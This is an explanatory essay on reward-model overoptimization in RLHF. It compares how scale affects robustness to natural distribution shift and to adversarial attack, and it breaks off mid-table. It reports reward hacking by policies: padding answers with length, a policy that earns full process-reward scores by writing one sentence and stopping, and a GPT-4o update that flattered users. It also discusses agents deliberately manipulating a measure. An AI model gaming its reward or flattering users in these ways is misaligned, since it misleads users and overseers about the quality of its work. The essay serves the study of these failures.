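# Reward model size and overoptimization: does exploitation follow the trend for distribution shift or for adversarial attack?

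## Reward models, overoptimization and the two kinds of robustness

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers to predict which ones people would prefer. Chatbot developers use reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive, and training a language model by trial and error takes far more judgments than people can supply. Developers instead collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores in place of further human judgments. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

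A language model trained heavily to maximize a reward model's score tends to drift toward answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. Larger reward models make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. It is less clear that they are also more robust when another system is optimizing against them, and research on other kinds of models offers two conflicting precedents.

### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

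In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, and much later work follows their setup. For each post, the team gathered summaries from several sources and showed them in pairs to labelers, who picked the better one, which produced a dataset of 64,832 choices. The reward model started as a language model that could already write summaries. The team gave it a new final layer that outputs a single number and trained it to give the higher number to the summary the labeler had picked.

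The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the average, over all the labeled pairs, of

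loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is about 0.05 when the reward model ranks a pair correctly by three points, and about 3.05 when it ranks the pair incorrectly by the same margin. The loss depends only on score gaps between answers to the same prompt, so the absolute level of the scores has no meaning. More importantly, the loss covers only the kinds of answer that labelers saw, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores any other kind.

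### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

The policy is the language model whose answers researchers want to improve. The simplest way to optimize it is best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the policy repeatedly writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

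Either way the answers move away from what the policy would have written at the start. KL divergence measures how far. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π, it is the average log ratio of their probabilities, over answers that π writes:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))], with y drawn from π

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a KL of zero means that the two policies behave identically. For best-of-n the standard formula is

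KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so picking the best of 1,000 answers comes to 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. Going to 60,000 answers only brings it to about 10.

The derivation starts by giving each possible answer its percentile by score, a number u between 0 and 1. For a single random answer, u is uniformly distributed. For the best of n, it has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The average log of that density is log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n), which is the formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the true KL. If a policy can give only two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), however large n is. The formula is accurate when any exact wording is so improbable that the n answers rarely include duplicates.

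In reinforcement learning the KL can keep growing as training continues, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. In the setup of Stiennon and colleagues, the policy maximizes r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where β sets the strength of the penalty. They used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. The second purpose suggests that the reward model's scores shouldn't be trusted far from its training data.

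### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

To test the effect of too little restraint, the same team optimized a range of policies, some lightly and some heavily, against an early version of their reward model. Labelers then compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, labelers liked them less while the reward model's predicted quality stayed high, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

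Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a cheaper way to study this, which was to let a large reward model play the part of the humans. Its score counts as the truth for the purposes of the experiment and goes by the name of gold reward. The score that the policy actually optimizes is the proxy reward. Overoptimization is what happens when further optimization raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. (They also fitted curves that relate the effect to reward model size.)

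They use answer length as an example. Suppose the longer answer was better in every training comparison. A reward model can then fit the data with the rule "longer is better", and the policy can raise its score by lengthening its answers. At some point the extra length stops helping the reader, but the score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had actually seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

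*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain in reward model score came from longer answers. On WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between long-form answers to questions, reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When answers of similar length from before and after training were compared, only 2% of the gain remained. On two other datasets, 27% and 53% remained. Still, simulated judges preferred the longer answers to the originals 58% of the time, though these judges may well have a length bias of their own. The results are good evidence of exploitation, meaning that a policy gains proxy reward through the reward model's errors rather than through better answers, but they don't show that the gold reward fell.

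Length bias has persisted despite several attempts to remove it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that scores correlate with length, from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math, comparing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). Padding changed the accuracy of all five. An older model favored padding, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, had the opposite bias and could rank a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

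Overoptimization differs from overfitting in the usual sense. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones, whereas an overoptimized policy earns high scores on held-out prompts too. Lambert concludes that the problem is measurement, not generalization. That seems right about the policy, but the reward model does fail to generalize, because it scores answers inaccurately when they come from a policy unlike the one that supplied its training data. The effect of scale depends on which kind of generalization failure this is.

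### Natural shift and adversarial examples

A natural distribution shift is a change in the data that nobody designed to cause errors. For example, an image classifier trained on one collection of photographs may be used on new photographs of the same kinds of object, with different lighting and backgrounds. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) studied such shifts in text in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They started from SQuAD, a reading test made of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote new questions in the same way about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and ran more than 100 existing models on them. The models' F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by an average of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points respectively. Human readers' scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points.

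An adversarial example is an input found by searching for one that the model gets wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to people. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, gave to a picture by altering pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They explained this by the large number of pixels in an image. An attacker can choose the direction of each tiny change so that they all push the output the same way, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

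For text, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to each SQuAD paragraph without changing the correct answer. Average F1 across sixteen models fell from 75 to 36. For one system, the drop depended heavily on how much the attacker searched. It scored 80.0 on the original paragraphs, 46.9 with a distracting sentence chosen at random, 34.2 when the attacker could try several sentences and keep the most damaging one, and 2.7 after a long search over arbitrary strings of words. Adversarial robustness is therefore always robustness to some type of attack with some search budget. On the same kind of task, models' scores fell 3.8 points on newspaper text, though the comparison is loose because the two teams tested different sets of models.

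### Why optimization against a reward model resembles both

Overoptimization can be seen as a result of distribution shift because a reward model trains on answers from the starting policy, then has to score answers from a policy that keeps changing. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that when no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy will not in general produce the best reward model for a later one. They retrained the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write, a method borrowed from the literature on distribution shift. This needed no new labels and gave better policies on a summarization task and a chatbot task. Since correcting for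 distribution shift helped, shift is presumably at least part of the problem.

Optimization selects answers because the reward model scores them highly, and among answers of equal quality, the overrated ones score highest. Optimization therefore favors the reward model's errors, as an attacker does. Ordinary distribution shift lacks this selection, since a newspaper article does not end up in a test set because a model misreads it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, accordingly says that a reward model should both fit existing labels well and be reliable in the regions that optimization will move toward.

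Optimization does not fully resemble an attack either. It selects for high scores, so it can pick an excellent answer that an attacker looking for bad answers with high scores would discard. Best-of-n also samples only from the policy and can make no answer more than n times as probable as it was, so best-of-1,000 will almost never return the sort of garbled text that a dedicated search can find. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on how much more probable an answer can become. How closely optimization resembles an attack probably depends on the method and on how much optimization is applied.

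### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" has two senses here. So far it has described a worst-case input found by search, which requires no intent. It is also used in "adversarial Goodhart", a category in David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of the ways Goodhart's law ("When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure") can operate. In that category, an agent deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they found might no longer hold once models could.

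Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, show that a policy can exploit a reward model without any such plan. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition math problems, using process reward models, which rate each step of a solution, unlike ordinary reward models. With one of them, the reward climbed above 0.8 out of 1 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. This response contained no mathematical mistakes because it made no mathematical claims. Ordinary training led the policy to exploit this second reward model even though the model had withstood the team's direct search for text that would inflate its scores.

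### The question about scale

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters. Each doubling of model size raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.8%, and each doubling of the training data raised it by about 1.1%. In other classifiers, scale has helped a good deal with natural distribution shift and much less with adversarial attacks. It is an open question which of these trends the exploitation of reward models follows, and an online exchange about whether scale is enough framed it in roughly these terms.

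If exploitation follows the trend for natural distribution shift, each generation of reward models would be harder to exploit even if nobody worked on exploitation directly, because developers are building them on larger language models anyway. If it follows the trend for adversarial attacks, reward models could keep improving on standard tests and remain nearly as easy to exploit. Developers would then need to work on robustness directly, for example through adversarial training, in which they train a model on attacks made against it.

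Standard tests can miss the problem. OpenAI shipped an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025 and rolled it back three days later because the model validated almost anything users told it. By Lambert's account, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the main rewards during training. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users who tried it in tests preferred it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy.

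## Natural distribution shift: what classifier studies found about scale

Most of the evidence that scale helps under natural distribution shift comes from image classifiers. Researchers run many trained models on an original test set and a shifted one, then see how the two accuracies relate. Much of this work uses ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

### A second ImageNet test set

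For nearly ten years researchers had tuned their models against the same ImageNet test images, so some of the apparent progress might have come from fitting those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set of 10,000 images with the original procedure. They took Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same period as the original images, and hired online workers to confirm the labels under the original instructions.

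Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points. AlexNet, an influential early network, went from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the model with the best original score went from 82.9% to 72.2%. If the cause had been tuning to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came at the end of years of tuning. But the ranking hardly changed, and better models tended to lose slightly less. A straight line described the relation well:

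new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 (in percentage points)

The slope is above 1, so each point of accuracy gained on the old test set came with slightly more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models recovered their original accuracies almost exactly.

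### Effective robustness

Since a better classifier does better on both test sets, high accuracy on shifted data does not by itself show that a model copes unusually well with the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two with a quantity they called effective robustness. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the fitted line predicts for a model whose original accuracy is x. Then

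effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(original accuracy)

For the model that scored 82.9% on the old ImageNet test, the line above predicts 1.11 × 82.9 − 20.2 = 71.8% on the new one. It scored 72.2%, so its effective robustness is 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. It beats AlexNet by 28 points on the new images, and its accuracy on the old test predicts nearly all of that lead.

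Taori and colleagues illustrate effective robustness with two invented models. Model A scores 80% on the original data and 75% on the shifted data, and model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted data, but the ImageNet line predicts 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B, so A has an effective robustness of +6.4 points and B has −3.7.

A model can also have high effective robustness and still be of little use. In one test on neighboring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarial training lowered one standard network's accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points, because it reduced the network's ordinary accuracy so much.

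The same team evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. A model's accuracy on the original test set predicted its accuracy on the remade one almost perfectly (R² = 1.00, where R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for). It predicted accuracy nearly as well on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles (R² = 0.95). Changing the architecture did not substantially raise accuracy above the line, and neither did most techniques designed to improve robustness. A model's resistance to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with its effective robustness on the remade test set (r = −0.05).

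The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, but the gains were small and uneven. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points. Another, trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, had −0.23 points. The team also trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the full set. Using less data of the same kind lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

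### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general these straight lines are by training more than 3,000 models and running over 100,000 evaluations. The models included neural networks of many designs as well as older methods such as nearest neighbors and random forests, and the older methods followed the same lines.

Their plots put both accuracies on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2, so the step from 84% to 98% is about as large as the step from 50% to 84%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in raw percentages has to bend somewhere. On the probit scale it can continue indefinitely, and the fits were considerably tighter than with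 raw percentages.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten categories) | CIFAR-10.2, a remade test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The remade ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
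| Rendered objects (estimating their pose) | Altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at other sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at other sites | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues ran the most useful experiments on scale, separately varying model size, training length, and the amount of training data (from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set). Each change moved models only along the existing line, with an R² of 0.99. A larger model trained on the same data does better under shift, but only by as much as its higher ordinary accuracy predicts.

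For some shifts, accuracy on the shifted data did not follow a linear trend with accuracy on the original data. One example was Camelyon17, where models detect tumors in tissue images and the shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the scatter. Adding plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the added noise instead had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

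### Why there is a line, and how an adversary breaks it

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines can arise. There are two classes of points in d dimensions, which form round Gaussian clouds of spread σ centered at μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weights θ sorts them with accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and adds to μ a vector of length β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives

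Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ)

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier, and the second scatters classifiers around that line. In d dimensions, when d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√d. With 10,000 dimensions the cosine is about 0.01, so the scatter almost vanishes.

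The argument requires that Δ be independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows θ can point Δ against it, which makes the cosine −1 and the second term a hundred times larger than a random shift would. The same shift can then reduce different classifiers' accuracy by very different amounts, and original accuracy no longer predicts accuracy after the shift. Optimization against a reward model also violates the independence condition, because the reward model's scores determine which answers the policy moves toward. We can't infer the size of the resulting effect from the toy model.

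ImageNet-A was built by a mild form of selection against a model. It contains only photographs from the web that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet did little better than chance on this set. Above that level, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. So the filtering had produced a test that was hard for one generation of models, and later models improved on it much faster than on the unfiltered shifts.

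### CLIP and the breadth of training data

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was clearly above the line. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and their captions from the web. It can classify ImageNet photographs zero-shot, meaning without any training on ImageNet itself, by matching them to the names of the categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) reported that zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven naturally shifted test sets. On the remade ImageNet test, CLIP lost 6 points, while most models lost 12.

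Fitting CLIP to ImageNet reduced the advantage. When Radford and colleagues trained a classifier on top of CLIP using the ImageNet training images, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equated with about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. CLIP also did poorly on MNIST, a classic and easy test. It correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits, fewer than logistic regression on raw pixels. The team searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that resembled MNIST digits.

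CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. Radford and colleagues had already found that architecture and model size did not affect its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five remaining possible explanations for that robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the training objective. The earlier subsampling experiments ruled out the number of images, since more images of the same kind had never raised effective robustness.

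To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained CLIP-style models on the pairs. These models fell on about the same line as ordinary classifiers trained on the same images. They also trained a model on the pictures alone from a much more varied collection of 15 million Flickr images, using captions only to find category names for about 11% of them. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the full collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. Changing the prompts and the training objective made little difference. They concluded that the breadth of the training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's advantage.

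"Scale" often refers to two changes that have different effects. Adding parameters, or more data of the same kind, moves a classifier up its line, while broader data can lift it above the line. By analogy, a developer who trains a larger reward model on the same comparisons should expect it to judge naturally shifted answers better, roughly in step with its improvement on held-out comparisons. (Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiment allows a related check, on whether validation loss predicts how a reward model fares under optimization.) In practice, a newer and larger base model has usually been pretrained on broader data too, so an improvement from one generation of reward models to the next doesn't show whether size or broader data was responsible.

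### Whether CLIP is really above the line

Effective robustness depends on the choice of original test set. Work on CLIP used ImageNet, although zero-shot CLIP models were never trained on it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on the varied Flickr collection. The Flickr models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the original test set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when held-out Flickr images were used instead.

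This happens because a model tends to score lower on a reference set unlike its training data, so the line predicts a low shifted accuracy that is easy to beat. Shi and colleagues therefore fitted a plane instead of a line, predicting shifted accuracy from accuracy on two reference sets, one for each kind of training data. The average effective robustness of the Flickr models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For models trained on LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, it fell from 5.96 to zero. The plane also fitted far better. On a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, R² for the comparison with LAION rose from 0.216 to 0.982.

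Models trained on broad data still get more of the shifted images right than ImageNet models of equal ImageNet accuracy. The plane suggests that this is because they are better on a wider range of ordinary images, and that they have no extra ability to handle unfamiliar ones. The method needs a sample of each model's training data, so it cannot be applied directly to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training set is private. Some downloaded models also stayed above the plane on particular tests, by 7.5 points in one case.

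The shifted images may also have been familiar to CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that web-scale datasets cover so many kinds of image that they may already include the styles a test is meant to hold back. CLIP's trouble with handwritten digits is consistent with this. Either way, the argument for broad data rests mostly on the model having seen something similar before. A policy under optimization may produce answers that resemble nothing in the reward model's training data, and broad data would help less with those.

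### When better models do worse

In the exceptions found so far, accuracy on one test set predicts little about accuracy on the other. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the relation can also reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on the original test set have lower accuracy on the shifted one. In their account, this requires both training labels with errors that the model fits exactly and inputs with many features irrelevant to the task.

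To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to put weight on irrelevant features, because the relevant ones point to the right answer. This may do little harm on ordinary test data, but it causes errors when a shift changes the irrelevant features. For a linear classifier, the team proved that, under certain conditions, the chance of such errors grows with the number of irrelevant features the model uses and the weight it puts on them. Spurious features, which happen to correlate with the right label in the training data, can also cause errors under shift by crowding out the relevant ones.

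They tested this on satellite images, using a dataset in which the region of the world was spuriously correlated with the label, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Across more than 400 training runs, the models that fitted the corrupted labels perfectly showed a negative relation between original and shifted accuracy. Models trained on clean labels showed the usual positive relation, and models that had noisy labels but did not fit them all showed a weaker positive one. In a simulated linear problem with noisy labels, adding training data raised original accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy, which is the clearest case here of scale reducing accuracy under shift.

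Human preference labels are noisy, and answer length is a spurious feature of the kind Sanyal and colleagues describe. But the reversal required models to memorize the label errors, so the risk is mainly for reward models trained for too long on too few comparisons.

Two papers from 2025 argue that accuracy on the line partly results from how researchers build their tests. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that popular benchmarks leave out the shifts in which a spurious correlation becomes harmful. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier that has seen cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand, and so takes any animal on grass for a cow. New photographs of cows on grass would not expose the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution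 Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent groups of images within standard shifted test sets for which accuracy on the line does not hold, even though the pooled results follow it.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data pooled from several sources, where the link between source and label changes after training. Accuracy on the worst-off group in the original data did not reliably predict that group's accuracy after the shift. But this comparison used only five runs with different random seeds, and five near-identical models may differ too little to show a linear relationship. The size of the shift predicted accuracy much better, with an R² between 0.86 and 0.97.

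This criticism matters for reward models because optimization tends to break the correlations they have learned, such as the one between length and quality. If the criticism is right, the natural-shift benchmarks with the neatest lines are the least like overoptimization.

### Language models

Later work found the same difference between size and data in language models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are snapshots of models taken during training. It plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on test tasks such as commonsense and science questions (lower loss is better), and the points followed smooth curves. Changing the pretraining text moved the curve substantially. Changing the number of layers, their width or the optimizer settings did not move it, and replacing the transformer architecture with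 Mamba, a very different design, moved it very little.

Training text made a clear difference between two transformers that each had 417 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the other on a version of The Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text. The Pile model had the lower average loss on general text (3.41 against 3.58) but the higher average loss on the test tasks (4.68 against 4.04). The study had no matched pairs of original and shifted test sets, so it supports the image results more by analogy than by replication.

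Other work on language models assumes the basic correlation. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) fine-tunes models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It statistically removes the effect of in-distribution performance before comparing results across shifted test sets, on the grounds that this effect would otherwise explain most of the agreement between them.

### Reward models under natural shift

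There is less direct evidence on reward models. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tests reward models that score answers about images, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on preference datasets other than the one they trained on. Such models can learn the shortcut of judging the text and neglecting the image. Larger models were more accurate overall, but all three sizes did poorly on the hardest dataset shifts. Giving less weight in training to examples the shortcut can solve raised average accuracy under shift by 6.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 6.8 for the 4-billion and 10.4 for the 8-billion. The largest model gained the most, so in this case larger size and training against the shortcut complemented each other.

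For reward models that score generated video, *SoliReward* (2025) reports large gains from 1 to 8 billion parameters and little more from 8 to 14 billion. On data unlike the training set, the average score gap between good and bad videos shrank at 14 billion, which the paper says may be due to overfitting because the model was too large for the amount of data. This is weaker evidence than a fall in accuracy, since the gap can shrink without more videos being ranked wrongly.

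Larger reward models do not always score higher on general reward model benchmarks either. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that in two families of ordinary reward models, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outscored versions with 20 or 27 billion. Its own reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, improved steadily as size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

These experiments each tested only three sizes, too few to establish whether reward models follow a line of their own, let alone whether a larger one ever rises above it. A proper test would need many reward models and matched sets of ordinary and shifted comparisons. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) has a suitable set of tests: held-out chat comparisons, the same comparisons with the answers paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish, and comparisons about mathematics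 and code. But it uses them to compare two types of reward model, not to measure the effect of size.

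## Adversarial attacks: what experiments on growing classifiers found

Researchers measure a model's adversarial robustness by its robust accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs that an attacker has made as damaging as it can within a set limit. For images, the limit is usually ε, the most that any pixel value may change.

The main defense is adversarial training, which tries to solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

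Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change to the pixels and L is the loss. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so attackers approximate it in small steps. More steps make the attack stronger but use more compute.

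### Adversarial training compared with extra data

Taori and colleagues attacked the same ImageNet models that they tested under natural shift. They ran 100-step attacks with four different limits, one of which let every pixel value change by up to 2 on the 0–255 scale. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack far more than extra data did, whereas under natural shift it was mainly extra data that had helped, and adversarial training mostly had not. Across four separately collected datasets, the correlation between a model's resistance to attack and its effective robustness ranged from −0.26 to 0.36.

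Broad training data alone did not protect models from attack. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP, which had done well under natural shift, was not robust to adversarial attacks. Broad data seems to help once training includes attacks. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a CLIP-style model trained adversarially on diverse data from the start. On a set of car photographs, its accuracy under attack was almost seven times that of the next-best model, an ordinary CLIP given adversarial training only afterwards. On unaltered images, it was at least as accurate as standard CLIP models.

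*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a seemingly more favorable result for size, with attack success on vision models falling by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but it defines attacks loosely. The figure is an average over random perturbations, masks, artificial corruptions and unusual renditions of objects, most of which involve no search for a particular model's weaknesses. Such tests resemble distribution shift more than attack, so it's no surprise that scale helped.

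### How far scale could take adversarial training

Researchers have studied the scaling of adversarial training most closely on CIFAR-10. Under the standard limit, which lets an attack change each pixel by up to 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 44% to 71% in the six years to 2023. Many of the best models were very large, which raised the question of how much additional compute could improve robustness.

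Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models with 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss function, the number of attack steps during training, and whether to add a million synthetic images. They then took the most robust model at each level of training compute and fitted a curve:

robust accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01

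With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02. A model at 60% would reach about 61.4%, and getting it to 70% would take about five million times the compute. The exponent has only one significant digit, so these figures are precise enough to show little more than that growth was very slow. Models that trained on the synthetic images gained more from compute. The team also followed an earlier group's published setup but got 59.92% robust accuracy, below the 63.58% that group had reported.

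Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more synthetic data, including 300 million different images for their best model. They fitted the loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become, and it depends on the quality of the synthetic images.

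The fit showed that earlier models were too large for their training data. With the same training compute, a 79-million-parameter model trained on more images beat the earlier 267-million-parameter model by about a percentage point. The team's best model reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time, and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images.

The fit also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOPs), or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their largest training runs used somewhat more than 10^21 FLOPs.

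To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had blurred the original object beyond recognition or turned it into a clear picture of something else. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%. Invalid images explain much of the ceiling, but the model is about 17 points behind people with or without them. Experiments on reward models face a similar difficulty, since an answer with a surprisingly high score may actually be good.

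### Language classifiers from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of how a language model's size affects its vulnerability to attack. The team used ten Pythia models, all trained on the same text, and several newer Qwen2.5 models. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned it on 20,000 examples of each task. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters for Pythia and between 0.5 and 14 billion for Qwen2.5.

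| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy before attack, smallest Pythia | Accuracy before attack, largest Pythia | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 10 |
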